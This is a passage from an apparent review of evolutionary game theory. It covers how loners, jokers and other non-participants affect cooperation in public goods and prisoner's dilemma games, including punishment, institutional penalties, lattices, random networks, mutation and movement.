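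In the prisoner's dilemma, playing earns more than staying out at a lower level of cooperation. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a cooperator and a defector earn b between them, and two defectors earn nothing. Because b is greater than 1, participants who play one another earn at least f per game on average, where f is the fraction of them who cooperate, however they are arranged on the lattice. With a loner payoff of σ = 0.3, playing therefore earns more on average than staying out once cooperators make up 30 per cent of the participants.

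Local comparison helps explain how average income can stay below σ. In a well-mixed population, any defector may meet a loner and copy it, so players start to leave the game as soon as playing yields less than σ. On a lattice, a defector deep inside a patch of defectors has no loner to copy and earns nothing until the loners reach it. Defectors at the edge of a cooperative cluster can earn more than their neighbours and keep spreading, even though each cooperator who becomes a defector reduces a group's combined income by r − 1.

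Szabó and Hauert interpret their result as a net gain from being able to play, but the gain is modest. Added up over four neighbours, a loner earns 1.20 and full cooperation pays 4. With loners present, the average income can exceed a loner's, but it stays far below 4. On random regular graphs, where every player also has four neighbours but the links are random, average income is lower still because cooperators find it harder to form clusters. In the public goods game of Hauert and colleagues, loners die out above an r of about 4.17, so high incomes beyond that point cannot be attributed to them.

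More cooperation doesn't always bring higher payoffs. When the loner option eliminated cooperators in Hauert and Szabó's two-player games, the population's payoff rose, because full cooperation yielded less than the loner's payoff of 0.80. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2025) finds a similar conflict in a game with commitments, where a strict rule produces more cooperation but a rule that tolerates exit can produce higher social welfare.

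### Non-participants who help or harm

People who stay out of a public project can still affect it. Khatun and colleagues give the example of a bridge between two villages. Villagers who cross the river in their own boats may help maintain the bridge or may damage it.

In Khatun and colleagues' model, a non-participant earns α instead of σ and adds β to the public good. Cooperators and defectors share these additions equally. The study varied α and β between −1 and 1 and used groups of five with r = 3, in a large well-mixed population that follows the replicator dynamics. The table gives the outcomes when mutation is very rare. The incomes follow from the payoffs, since strategies that coexist at an equilibrium earn the same.

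| Non-participant's income α | Effect on the public good β | Long-run outcome | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Zero | Cycles of all three strategies | α |
| Positive | Positive, smaller than α | Stable mixture of all three strategies | α |
| Positive | Positive, larger than α | Defectors and non-participants | α |
| Zero or positive | Negative | Non-participants only | α |
| Negative | Zero or positive | Defectors only | 0 |
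| Negative | Negative | Defectors only or non-participants only, depending on the start | 0 or α |

Cooperation survives only in the first two rows. Apart from the line β = 0, that is the region where α > β > 0, which covers one eighth of the values Khatun and colleagues examined. They conclude that optional participation has a limited role in sustaining cooperation. But the fraction makes the benefit look narrower than it is, because α is negative in half of the cases. Staying out then gives a lower payoff than mutual defection, and the original argument for loners already excluded such cases.

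The table also shows that the objection about income applies even when non-participants add to the public good, because nobody earns more than α in the long run.

β does not change the comparison between cooperation and defection, because cooperators and defectors receive the same share of it. The critical density of non-participants therefore remains 46 per cent. What β changes is how attractive it is to join the game. When β is positive, a rise in the number of non-participants brings more help to each participant, which draws people back into the game. This damps the swings, and the population settles into a stable mixture. When β is negative, a rise in the number of non-participants brings more damage, which drives out still more participants and widens the swings. With β = 0, neither happens, and the orbits are closed.

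Help also reduces cooperation. With α = 0.5, the equilibrium has about 13 per cent cooperators when β = 0 and 9 per cent when β = 0.2. The additions make playing worthwhile with fewer cooperators, so more defectors can stay in the game.

Cooperators disappear when the help is large enough. At α = 0.4 and β = 0.9, the population settles at 69 per cent defectors and 31 per cent non-participants, which is too few non-participants to give cooperators an advantage. Khatun and colleagues place the limit for cooperation at α = β, where non-participants make up half of a population without cooperators. But their equations give a critical density of 46 per cent non-participants, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.86β, so cooperation survives over a slightly wider range than they state.

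Non-participants who help others but earn nothing do not sustain cooperation. In *Constructive agents nullify the ability of destructive agents to foster cooperation*, Dong, He and colleagues (2024) found that a population with such players still ended up close to full defection. Defectors earn at least zero, so they have no reason to leave the game.

Harm blocks a different step of the cycle, the return from non-participation to cooperation. At α = 0.5 and β = −0.8, cooperators in a population of non-participants decline unless they make up more than 35 per cent of it, so everyone ends up a non-participant. At α = −0.5 and β = −0.8, a population of only defectors and non-participants ends up all defectors if defectors start above 62 per cent, and all non-participants otherwise.

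More frequent mutation helps only when the damage is mild. With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, Khatun and colleagues found continuing cycles at α = 0.8 and β = −0.05. With these values, the threshold for cooperators is only 4 per cent, low enough for a steady supply of mutants to cross it. Cooperation did not return when α and β were both negative.

### The joker model

*The Joker effect* (Arenas, Camacho and colleagues, 2011) reached the opposite conclusion about harm in an earlier model. It studied "jokers", players who earn nothing and damage the public good. Each joker does damage d, which cooperators and defectors share equally. Defectors among jokers earn less than zero, so jokers displace them. Cooperators can then displace the jokers, and defectors displace the cooperators.

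Whether the population returns to cooperation depends on what a lone cooperator earns. Arenas and colleagues let the game go ahead with a single participant. In a group of n players, a cooperator among n − 1 jokers contributes 1, gets back r, and bears all the damage, d from each joker. Its payoff is therefore r − 1 − (n − 1)d. Jokers earn zero, so cooperators can displace them if this payoff is positive. With n = 5 and r = 3, d has to be below 0.5. At d = 0.4, for example, a lone cooperator earns 0.4.

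Khatun and colleagues require at least two participants for a public good, so a lone cooperator cannot earn r − 1 = 2 from its own contribution. They write that this player acts as a non-participant and earns α, but their payoff formula also adds the full effect of the other group members, (N − 1)β. With α = 0 and β = −0.4, which corresponds to d = 0.4, the lone cooperator gets −1.60 and cannot spread.

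This extra term determines whether rare cooperators can return. Without it, a lone cooperator would earn the same as the non-participants around it, as in the original loner game. Two cooperators who met in a group of five would share the damage from the three non-participants and earn 2 − 0.60 = 1.40 each, so cooperators could spread, though slowly at first.

A later model supports this reading. In *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a lone participant only the non-participant's income. Their finite population also includes punishers. With r = 3, cooperators can still replace non-participants who earn 0.5 and each take 1 from the public good, although the probability of that transition falls from 0.16 to 0.05. The finding that harmful non-participants rule out cooperation therefore depends heavily on how a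 model treats a lone participant.

Jokers help only if they do some damage. When Arenas and colleagues set the damage, d, to zero, non-participants still made the groups smaller, but cooperators died out and most of the population defected. A non-participant who earns nothing has no advantage over a defector who earns nothing. The cycle starts only if staying out yields a higher payoff than mutual defection, either because non-participants receive a payoff of their own or because they reduce the payoff of defectors.

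Help and harm can also cancel out. Dong and colleagues added their constructive agents to a population with jokers and found that cooperation still recurred if the jokers' damage was greater than the constructive agents' benefit. If the benefit was greater, the joker effect disappeared. Both kinds of non-participant earn zero, so selection favours neither, and mutation tends to equalise their numbers. The net effect on defectors is then the damage minus the benefit, and they leave the game only if the damage is larger.

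Jokers also produce a different kind of cycle from loners. With jokers and no mutation, the swings widen, and the population spends longer and longer near each of the three pure states. A small amount of mutation turns these swings into a cycle of fixed size, which the population approaches from almost any starting mixture. Arenas and colleagues report that mutation instead replaces loner cycles with a stable mixture. Above a mutation rate of about 1 per cent, joker cycles end in a stable mixture too.

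*Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (Requejo, Camacho and colleagues, 2012) reports joker cycles in populations of 100 and 1,000 players under three imitation rules. When players always copied a higher earner and mutation was rare, the population spent about a third of its time in each pure state. With r = 3, players earn 2 under full cooperation and nothing in the other two states, so their average income is about 0.67.

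A finite population can lose all its jokers and remain fully cooperative until a mutant defector appears. During that time its members earn more than a joker would, so average income does not always equal the non-participant's payoff, even in a well-mixed population. This gain depends on mutation being rare, since defectors typically dominated at high mutation rates.

### Whether a lattice would widen the range

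The models of helpful and harmful non-participants discussed so far all assume well-mixed populations, and in the standard loner game a lattice can let cooperators survive under a wider range of conditions. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma and, when σ is below 1, in some public goods games with r below 2. At σ = 1, however, Szabó and Hauert found the same lower limit of r = 2 as in a well-mixed population.

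A lattice could plausibly help cooperators against harmful non-participants, because cooperators there need not invade one at a time. Suppose each player plays one game with its four neighbours, with r = 3, α = 0.5 and β = −0.8. On a straight border with non-participants, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and one non-participating neighbour. It earns 2 − 0.80/4 = 1.80, well above the non-participant's 0.50. A defector on such a border, with three defecting neighbours, earns −0.20. Cooperators would therefore advance against non-participants, and non-participants against defectors. In Khatun and colleagues' well-mixed model, by contrast, only non-participants remain at the same values.

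When α is also negative, the result depends on how negative it is. At α = −0.5, the defector's −0.20 is better than the non-participant's −0.5, so defectors advance and the cycle breaks. At α = −0.1, non-participants advance. Khatun and colleagues suggest that population structure might allow cooperation to survive when both values are negative, but by this calculation it could do so for only some of those values.

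However, movement along straight borders does not fully predict which strategy survives. In the compulsory game at r = 3, cooperators also advance along straight borders but die out because they lose more ground at rough edges than they gain at straight ones. Only simulations can settle the question, and no lattice version of Khatun and colleagues' model seems to have been published yet.

Related models with population structure do not cover the same range of incomes and effects. *Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive agents* (2016) puts the joker game on a network, where some parts can cycle in step while others do not. In *Defensive withdrawal or benefit radiation* (2025), players learn from their payoffs whether to take part. When aspirations are below the highest payoff a cooperator can earn, cooperators withdraw from some games and form barriers against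 exploitation.

Even in structured populations, the outcome depends on what non-participants earn. *Exit options sustain altruistic punishment* (2025) studies networked populations that also include punishers. It finds that the outcome is highly sensitive to the payoff for leaving and describes the exit option as "not a panacea".

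## The case that loners matter mainly by helping punishment and commitment take hold

Loners may also help by letting another mechanism get started, which then sustains cooperation after the loners are gone. The best-studied such mechanism is costly punishment, in which players who contribute also give up some of their own payoff to fine those who don't. Punishment works once punishers are common, but a few punishers in a population of defectors lose heavily. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, proposed loners as the solution to this problem.

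### How punishers get in

Their model has a well-mixed population of 100, with N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. After each game, every punisher imposes a fine of 1 on each defector in its group, at a cost to itself of 0.30 per fine. In the compulsory game, a single punisher among defectors loses 0.40 on its contribution and spends 1.20 on fining the other four players, so it earns −1.60, while nearly all the defectors earn nothing. In a large population of only these two strategies, punishers earn more than defectors once they make up more than about 31 per cent of the population.

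Loners remove this barrier because they displace the defectors first. A punisher in a population of loners has nobody to fine, so it earns the same as an ordinary cooperator. Both can spread as soon as two contributors meet. If a few defectors remain, most games are between two players, so a punisher rarely has more than one defector to fine. In such a pair, the fine cuts the defector's payoff from 1.50 to 0.50, which is less than a loner earns.

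Once punishers are established, a defector who joins four of them receives 2.40 from the pool and pays 4 in fines. Cooperators who don't punish make the population vulnerable, because they earn as much as punishers while there are no defectors, and their number drifts by chance. Defecting in a full group gains 0.40 before fines, and the expected fine is four times the punishers' share of the contributors, so defectors can invade only when that share has fallen below a tenth. The population then goes back through defection to abstention, where punishers can become established again.

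James Fowler made the argument earlier, but in a model where a cooperator could play the public goods game alone. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues corrected this by requiring at least two participants. The equations for an infinitely large population then give no clear answer, so the team's result depends on chance events in a finite population.

### Time spent in each state

When mutation is very rare, the population nearly always consists of a single strategy, and the outcome depends on how likely one mutant is to take over. In the 2007 model, a loner takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.25, and a defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.08. A cooperator and a punisher each have a 0.07 probability of taking over a population of loners. A cooperator takes over a population of punishers only by drift, with probability 0.01. A population of punishers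 therefore lasts much longer than a population of any other strategy.

The table gives the share of time the population spends in each state. The average incomes follow from these shares, since the population earns 2 when everyone contributes, 1 when everyone is a loner and nothing when everyone defects.

| Game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
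| Compulsory, with punishers | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0 |
| Voluntary, without punishers | – | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.26 |
| Voluntary, with punishers | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 1.81 |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% | 1.56 |

In the voluntary game with punishers, loners fill the population only 9 per cent of the time, but without them contributors fall from 86 per cent to zero. This strongly supports the idea that loners matter as a state the population passes through on its way to cooperation. The objection that a population with loners earns no more than σ does not hold here, because the average payoff is nearly twice σ.

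The last row shows that cooperation falls when punishers fine loners as heavily as defectors. A punisher that arrives in a population of loners must then pay to fine everyone it meets, and its chance of taking over falls from 0.07 to 0.005. Fining cooperators who fail to punish makes little difference, since punishers, cooperators and defectors are rarely present together.

The result also depends on how often players try new strategies. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) made loners less likely than other players to try another strategy, as they might be if joining a game seems risky. Loners could then replace punishers as the most common type.

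We can calculate how reluctant the loners have to be when selection is so strong that a strategy that earns more always takes over. A single contributor then takes over a population of loners half the time, because it has no advantage until a second contributor appears. If all mutations are equally likely, a population of M players consists of punishers (M + 2)/(M + 8) of the time, or 94 per cent when M = 100. If loners try other strategies ten times less often, punishers still hold 81 per cent and loners 16 per cent. The two become about equal only when loners are about fifty times less likely to try other strategies. In a population of 20, a factor of about eleven is enough, so the objection is stronger for small populations.

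Frequent mutation also weakens the case for loners, because punishment can then take hold without them. According to EvoLudo, moderate mutation rates can produce high levels of cooperation even in compulsory games with punishers. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues explain that mutation keeps supplying defectors, which keeps the punishers active and stops cooperators from undermining them.

### When people who stay out still benefit

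Loners in these models give up their share of the public good. Mathew and Boyd (2009), in *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?*, showed that loners' role in helping punishment become established depends on this assumption. The assumption fails for a public good like a flood wall around a village, which also protects residents who refuse to help build it.

Suppose the pool is shared among all five people invited, including the loners. If two people contribute and three are loners, the pool is 6, or 1.20 each. After subtracting their contributions, the contributors have 0.20 each, while the loners have 2.20. A contributor gets back only 0.60 from their own contribution no matter how few people take part, so contributors cannot displace loners and punishers cannot become established.

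Opting out must also yield a higher payoff than mutual defection. It does not if free riders can earn the outside income σ and still claim a share of the pool.

A third condition is that even a pair of contributors must earn more than loners. In the standard model, two contributors earn as much per head as five, but many projects, such as dams and irrigation canals, need more than two people. If a pair's contributions were multiplied by 1.8 instead of 3, each contributor would earn 0.80, less than a loner, and cooperation could not restart from a pair.

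Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues accept part of this limit. They give the climate as an example of a public good that nobody can opt out of, and their model predicts widespread defection there. Their mechanism applies best to small-scale joint ventures that can exclude outsiders, which leaves out many of the largest collective problems.

### When loners can punish and be punished

In the 2007 model only contributors can punish, and in its main version they can punish only defectors. Rand and Nowak dropped both restrictions in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (2011). Each player in their model cooperates, defects or stays out, and also either punishes or spares each of those three types, which gives 24 strategies instead of four.

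They calculated the outcome for 100,000 random combinations of r, σ, the fine and its cost. Contributors averaged 34 per cent of the population without punishment, 87 per cent with the four original strategies and 34 per cent with all 24. Contributors were a minority in more than 98 per cent of the combinations when all 24 strategies were included.

This happens because every strategy can now defend itself against the one that would displace it. The three most common strategies were loners who punish cooperators (22 per cent), cooperators who punish defectors (21 per cent) and defectors who punish loners (20 per cent). Punishment slows every step of the cycle and gives cooperators no special advantage. It also wastes income, but any single strategy that gave it up would lose its defence.

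Rand and Nowak's averages mostly reflect very harsh punishment. The average fine was 7.45, more than seven times a player's contribution. In the combinations where contributors exceeded 65 per cent, the fine averaged 0.11. But harshness alone does not explain the result, because cooperation also failed to dominate with the fine of 1 and the cost of 0.30 used in 2007.

García and Traulsen replied in *Leaving the loners alone* (2012). In their version, loners can neither punish nor be punished, which leaves nine strategies. The original result returns even though defectors can still punish cooperators. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compared the three sets again and found that when selection is strong, the sets of four and nine strategies give the same level of cooperation, but the set of 24 does not.

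The cycle helps to explain why the restriction matters so much. Loners displace defectors, so defectors cannot protect themselves by punishing cooperators. They would have to punish loners, and loners would have to punish cooperators. Neither is possible with nine strategies, so both steps back towards cooperation stay open, while punishers can still block the step from cooperation to defection.

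García and Traulsen justify the restriction with the example of a group hunt, where someone who stays away cannot see who contributed and so has no reason to punish anyone. It is less clear whether the hunters could punish the absentee, and García and Traulsen accept that this depends on the situation. Other farmers may be unable to punish someone who leaves an irrigation scheme, but a worker who refuses to join a strike still meets the strikers. The four-strategy model is harder to defend as a general account, because half of its strategies contribute and only a quarter defect, which favours cooperation even before selection acts.

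Rand and Nowak also ran two online experiments. In the first, 73 people chose between joining a public goods game and taking a fixed 50 cents, and then played a compulsory game with new partners. About a third took the fixed payment. In the compulsory game, they contributed about 20 of their 40 cents, while the others contributed 31.

The second experiment, with 196 people, added punishment to the compulsory game. People who had opted out earlier spent about twice as much on punishing those who contributed at least as much as they did. This supports the prediction that people inclined to stay out also tend to punish cooperators. But they were playing a game they could not leave, so the result does not show that loners would seek out and punish cooperators from outside, the behaviour that García and Traulsen rule out.

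Reputation may reduce the punishment of cooperators without banning any kind of punishment. In *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game*, Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021) let players base their behaviour on others' reputations. Reputation and punishment together produced high cooperation and almost eliminated the punishment of cooperators, as long as loners did not have a worse reputation than defectors. As in the 2007 model, treating loners too harshly prevents a return to cooperation.

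### Penalties from an institution

Punishment can also come from an institution instead of the players. In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) found that when people can opt out, even a modest institutional penalty on free riders breaks the cycle and establishes cooperation.

An example shows how loners reduce the penalty needed. Suppose an institution has a fixed budget for fines in each group and divides it equally among the group's defectors. With N = 5 and r = 3, a player gains 0.40 by defecting. A budget of 0.50 deters a single defector among four cooperators, who would pay the full amount. But when all five defect, each pays only 0.10, and nobody gains by contributing. In the compulsory game, the budget has to exceed 2 before defectors start to contribute.

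If players can leave, loners displace defectors, because a loner earns 1 and a defector earns −0.10. Contributors then displace the loners, and the budget of 0.50 is enough to keep defectors out. The institution needs only a fifth of the penalty that would convert a population of defectors directly. Sasaki (2013) states more generally, in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, that any penalty large enough to make both cooperation and defection stable in the compulsory game leads to cooperation in the optional one.

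Loners add little to the effect of rewards, according to the 2012 study. In the same example, a reward of 0.50 shared among contributors is enough to induce the first player in a group of defectors to contribute. Once there are five contributors, each receives only 0.10, and defecting yields a higher payoff. Loners help a population leave defection, but they do not make rewards more effective once everyone contributes.

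### Outside effects, admission and commitment

Song and colleagues found, in their 2025 preprint and a 2026 article, that punishers come to dominate at a lower r when non-participants help the public good, and at a higher r when non-participants harm it.

The first few contributors can outearn non-participants more easily if non-participants add to the pool, and less easily if they take from it. Suppose that non-participants earn 0.5 and that two contributors meet three of them. If the non-participants have no effect on the pool, the contributors earn more than 0.5 when r is above 1.5. This threshold falls to 1.2 if each non-participant adds 0.2 to the pool and rises to 1.8 if each takes away 0.2. The effect is moderate in this range, so loners do not have to be perfectly neutral to help cooperation get started.

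The loner's payoff also matters. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection on the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2022) combines voluntary participation with competition between groups. Voluntary participation increased cooperation relative to compulsory participation only for some values of the loner's payoff and only in relatively large groups. Cooperation dropped sharply when that payoff exceeded a certain value.

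In some models, cooperation depends less on the freedom to stay out than on the power to exclude others. In *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014) simulated groups whose members judge candidates by reputation. Cooperation failed when anyone could join, even though candidates were free to stay away. It lasted when every existing member had to approve a newcomer. Abstention alone lets defectors enter whenever the game becomes profitable again, while ostracism keeps out those with a bad record.

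The exit option can also be combined with commitment. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, players first decide whether to accept a mutual commitment. They then cooperate, defect or leave, and their choice can depend on whether the commitment was formed. The exit option made players more willing to commit but produced little cooperation, because most of them left.

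Cooperation increased when an institution rewarded committed players. Rewarding only those who cooperated worked better than rewarding everyone who did not defect, because the looser rule let players commit, opt out of the game and still collect the reward. Here loners help commitment take hold, but commitment does not secure cooperation without a further incentive. The case that loners matter mainly by helping a mechanism take hold is therefore weaker for commitment than for punishment.

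### What carries over to a lattice

Nearly all of these results come from well-mixed populations, where punishers cannot become established among defectors without loners. On a lattice, a cluster of punishers may be able to do so without loners.

In Szabó and Hauert's five-player lattice game with r = 3 and the 2007 fines added, a punisher on a straight border with defectors earns 1.10, while the defector opposite earns −0.40. A single defector surrounded by punishers earns −1.60, compared with 2.40 when surrounded by ordinary cooperators. Punishment therefore removes the main weakness of a cooperative cluster, its vulnerability to defectors.

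Small clusters of punishers remain vulnerable. A punisher with one punishing neighbour and three defecting ones earns −0.70, which is less than a defector earns if that punisher is its only punishing neighbour. If loners replace two of the three defectors, the punisher earns 0.70. Loners could help a small cluster grow, and the larger cluster would depend on them less. If the punishers then eliminated the defectors, the loners would disappear too.

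Simulations without loners confirm that punishment can work differently in spatial games. *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) examines how costly punishment spreads in a spatial public goods game. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) adds defectors who punish cooperators and finds that they do little damage when r is high enough for clustering alone to sustain cooperation.

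Few spatial models include both loners and punishers. *Exit options sustain altruistic punishment* compares well-mixed and networked populations in a prisoner's dilemma. The exit option did little for punishers in well-mixed populations but allowed them to survive on networks, where the strategies could cycle or the outcome could depend on their starting mixture. In two-player games, then, loners seem to help punishment only when the population has spatial structure, which they also need to sustain ordinary cooperation.

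Ohdaira (2026), in *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference solves the problem of antisocial punishment*, studies Rand and Nowak's problem on regular, random and scale-free ring lattices. Cooperators, defectors and loners can all punish, with a probability that depends on the difference in payoff. Ohdaira concludes that this form of punishment overcomes antisocial punishment. The restriction that García and Traulsen place on loners may therefore be unnecessary when punishment depends on payoff differences.

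Players can also respond to defectors by abstaining. *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) added tolerant players, who cooperate when a group contains few enough defectors and otherwise abstain. They can deny defectors a contribution without giving up any of their own payoff to fine them. Tolerant players competed best against defectors and permanent loners when players with different levels of tolerance were present together, and these mixtures could stabilize full cooperation where defection would otherwise have dominated. Conditional abstention can therefore do more than unconditional abstention, since ordinary loners on a lattice keep cooperators in the population but do not permanently protect any cluster of them.

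## Whether the network, noise and movement decide the outcome

On a square lattice, cooperators, defectors and loners can coexist in steady proportions, and several features of the model could explain this. Players have few neighbours, keep them permanently and live close to their neighbours' other neighbours. They never move, and they sometimes copy a neighbour who earns no more than they do. Researchers have changed each of these features, mostly in the prisoner's dilemma.

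### Four neighbours anywhere in the population

Szabó and Hauert also ran their prisoner's dilemma on a random regular graph, where each player's four permanent neighbours can be anywhere in the population. With σ = 0.3 and K = 0.1, loners survive once the temptation b exceeds 1.03858, which is close to the threshold of 1.0262 on the lattice.

The two networks differ more at higher b. From b = 1.485, the shares of the three strategies oscillate on the random graph, and the swings widen as b increases. Above about b = 1.82, the swings grow over time until a strategy dies out. The lattice shows no such oscillations. At b = 1.5, where the lattice settled at steady shares, a random graph of 500,000 players entered a permanent cycle.

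Much of this difference comes from the distance between players. On a square lattice of a million players, two players are 500 links apart on average, so a wave of defectors takes a long time to cross it and the cycles in distant regions stay out of phase. On a random graph of the same size, a player can reach most others in about 13 links, so a local surge of defectors soon affects everyone and the local cycles synchronize.

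### The first strategy to die out

With b = 1.8 and a million players, about 87 per cent of runs on the random graph ended with loners only and 13 per cent with defectors only. This value of b is just below the threshold of 1.82, but the swings are already so wide that chance can eliminate a strategy even in a population this large.

Imitation cannot bring back a lost strategy, so the first extinction decides which strategy wins. If loners die out first, defectors displace cooperators at b = 1.8. If cooperators die out first, loners displace defectors. If defectors die out first, cooperators displace loners. In each case, the winner is the strategy that the extinct one used to displace.

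Cooperators died out first in about 87 per cent of the runs. They are probably most at risk because a lone cooperator among loners has no advantage until a second one appears next to it. A single loner among defectors earns 1.20 while its neighbours earn only 0.30, so loners start to spread at once. Szabó and Hauert note that the odds depend on the payoffs, the starting mixture and the population size, so the 87 per cent figure applies only to this case.

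Defectors can die out first in the lattice public goods game near r = 2, because their average number shrinks there but the random fluctuations in that number do not. For a lattice with M sites on each side, Szabó and Hauert's results imply that the ratio of the average to the typical fluctuation is proportional to (r − 2)M. If r is half as far from 2, the lattice must be twice as wide, with four times as many players, to keep the defectors equally safe from extinction.

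A simulation on too small a lattice can end with only cooperators, which makes loners look more effective than they are. Szabó and Hauert avoided this by using very large lattices and either lowering r gradually or starting with strips of defectors and loners in a population of cooperators.

### Why pair approximation fits the random graph better

Pair approximation tracks only pairs of neighbours. It assumes that, given a player's strategy, the strategies of its neighbours are independent of one another. To calculate how a pair changes, Szabó and Hauert consider the two players and their six other neighbours. Every player has four neighbours on both networks, so the method makes the same prediction for both.

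| Prisoner's dilemma, σ = 0.3, K = 0.1 | Loners survive above | Oscillations begin at | A strategy dies out above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | b = 1.0262 | No oscillations | No extinction |
| Random regular graph | b = 1.03858 | b = 1.485 | b ≈ 1.82 |
| Pair approximation | b = 1.0485 | b = 1.467 | b ≈ 1.85 |

The prediction is much closer to the results on the random graph because that network has few short loops. On a square lattice, a player's northern and eastern neighbours share another neighbour, so they can affect each other without involving the player. A lattice of a million players has a million of these four-link loops. A random regular graph with four links per player has only about ten on average, however large it is. A player's neighbours are therefore nearly independent of one another on the random graph, as the method assumes.

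### Shortcuts and temporary partners

Very few random links are enough to make a network behave differently from a lattice. Szabó and Vukov (2004), in *Cooperation for volunteering and partially random partnerships*, permanently rewired some of the lattice's links while leaving every player with four neighbours. In a separate test, they kept the lattice but sometimes replaced a neighbour with a random player for a single step. They used the same σ and K, but a cooperator lost 0.10 against a defector instead of earning nothing.

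Oscillations began at b ≈ 1.38 when 3 per cent of the links were rewired, and at b ≈ 1.20 when each neighbour had a 3 per cent chance of temporary replacement. At b = 1.5, a replacement rate of 1.1 per cent was enough to start them. Szabó and Vukov report that a strategy dies out above about 2.1 per cent at this b, but they also show a lasting cycle at 3 per cent, so the upper limit is uncertain.

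Keeping the same partners matters more than having a regular lattice. If players get four new random partners at each step, only loners survive, as in a well-mixed population. If all links are random but permanent, cooperators, defectors and loners can coexist over most of the range of b. When a neighbour copies a player with permanent links, a cooperator benefits because the two can then cooperate, while a defector loses income. With temporary partners, both effects fall mostly on other players.

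Szabó and Vukov needed at least a million players to study these cycles, because small populations soon ended up with a single strategy. Imitation alone would therefore probably not preserve all three strategies for long in a community of a few hundred people with many long-distance contacts.

*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* reports that enough shortcuts also produce oscillations in the voluntary public goods game. It describes a rock-paper-scissors model in which the loser of an encounter either adopts the winner's strategy or cuts the link and finds another partner. As losers cut links more often, the strategies' shares stop being steady and begin to oscillate, and then extinction follows. At still higher rates, the steady shares return.

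### Mutation

If players sometimes change strategy spontaneously (mutation), a lost strategy can return. Mutation can also damp oscillations. In a well-mixed rock-paper-scissors model described in the review, each species removes another at rate p and reproduces into empty space at rate q. The mixture is steady if the mutation rate exceeds pq/(6(p + 3q)) and cycles if the rate is lower. When p and q are both 1, the threshold is about 0.042.

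In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma game with volunteering in Newman-Watts small-world networks*, Wu, Xu and colleagues added mutation to a voluntary prisoner's dilemma with σ = 0.3. They started with a lattice of 40,000 players and added random shortcuts. A player mutates only when it has the same strategy and the same average payoff as all its neighbours. All three strategies survived at every temptation and number of shortcuts they tested.

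Mutation is strong in this model. A defector surrounded by defectors always becomes a loner, and a loner surrounded by loners has a one in three chance of becoming a cooperator. With b = 1.02, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators becomes a defector 44 per cent of the time and a loner 13 per cent of the time. The mutation rule therefore builds in much of the cycle that imitation would otherwise have to create.

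In Wu and colleagues' model, oscillations are strong only when the temptation to defect, b, is close to 1 and the network has many shortcuts. In Szabó and Vukov's model, they appear when b is high. Wu and colleagues explain that a high b creates large patches of defectors, which mutation quickly breaks up. But their players also imitate differently, choosing whom to copy in proportion to average payoff, so the difference between the models may not be due to mutation alone.

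### Copying a neighbour who earns the same

Imitation noise also lets players copy neighbours whose payoff equals their own. In *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma*, Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues (2019) found that this can decide whether cooperators survive. On a full lattice of 160,000 players with b = 1.4 and σ = 0.5, all three strategies coexisted under the usual rule with K = 0.1. When players instead copied only neighbours who earned strictly more, cooperators died out and the lattice froze with isolated defectors among loners.

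With σ = 0.5, a defector with four loner neighbours earns 2, as does each of the loners. The defector copies a loner in half of the comparisons under the usual rule, but never under the strict rule. The defectors that remain under the strict rule then stop cooperators from building larger clusters.

The strict rule does not have this effect in every loner game. In the lattice public goods game that Hauert and colleagues published in *Science*, players never copied a neighbour who earned the same or less, yet cooperators survived at every r above 2. Szabó and Hauert found that realistic changes in σ, the noise K and the cost of switching strategies did not change the general behaviour of their public goods game. The voluntary prisoner's dilemma seems to depend more on how players treat equal payoffs.

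### Empty sites and movement

Movement can remove the isolated defectors even when players copy only higher earners. Cardinot and colleagues left some sites empty and let players move to empty neighbouring sites. Players who earned less than the average around them were more likely to move. When two isolated defectors meet among loners, each earns 1.50 from its three loner neighbours and nothing from the other defector. The loners earn 2, so the defectors copy them. Cooperators can then spread among the loners and restart the cycle. Empty sites did not restore the cycle when nobody could move.

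The outcome depends on how full the lattice is, and it changes at a density of about 59 per cent, the percolation threshold, below which the occupied sites no longer form a connected network across the lattice. Above this threshold, the three strategies coexisted for a wide range of b and σ under both copying rules. Below it, cooperators could take over completely, and did so more easily as the density fell. Under the usual copying rule, populations at densities between 5 and 10 per cent ended up with either cooperators only or loners only. At 5 per cent or less, loners always won.

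Empty sites can also eliminate loners. *Risk and interaction aversion* (Canova and Arenzon, 2017) begins with players who stay in place on a partly empty lattice, with σ = 0.3. At a density of 65 per cent, loners died out for every b up to about 1.5, although defectors were usually common in that range. The empty sites hinder the movement of the borders between cooperators and defectors and leave the defectors in small, separate patches. Loners can take over a patch but cannot reach the next one. Once the loners had died out, the share of cooperators was the same as in the compulsory game.

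When Canova and Arenzon let players move at random, coexistence returned, even at densities well below 59 per cent. However, faster movement generally increased the share of loners and reduced the shares of cooperators and defectors. At low densities, small groups of cooperators lived among a large majority of loners, whereas in Cardinot and colleagues' model cooperators could take over. The movement rule probably explains much of this difference, because when movement depends on payoff, players who do well among cooperators are less likely to leave.

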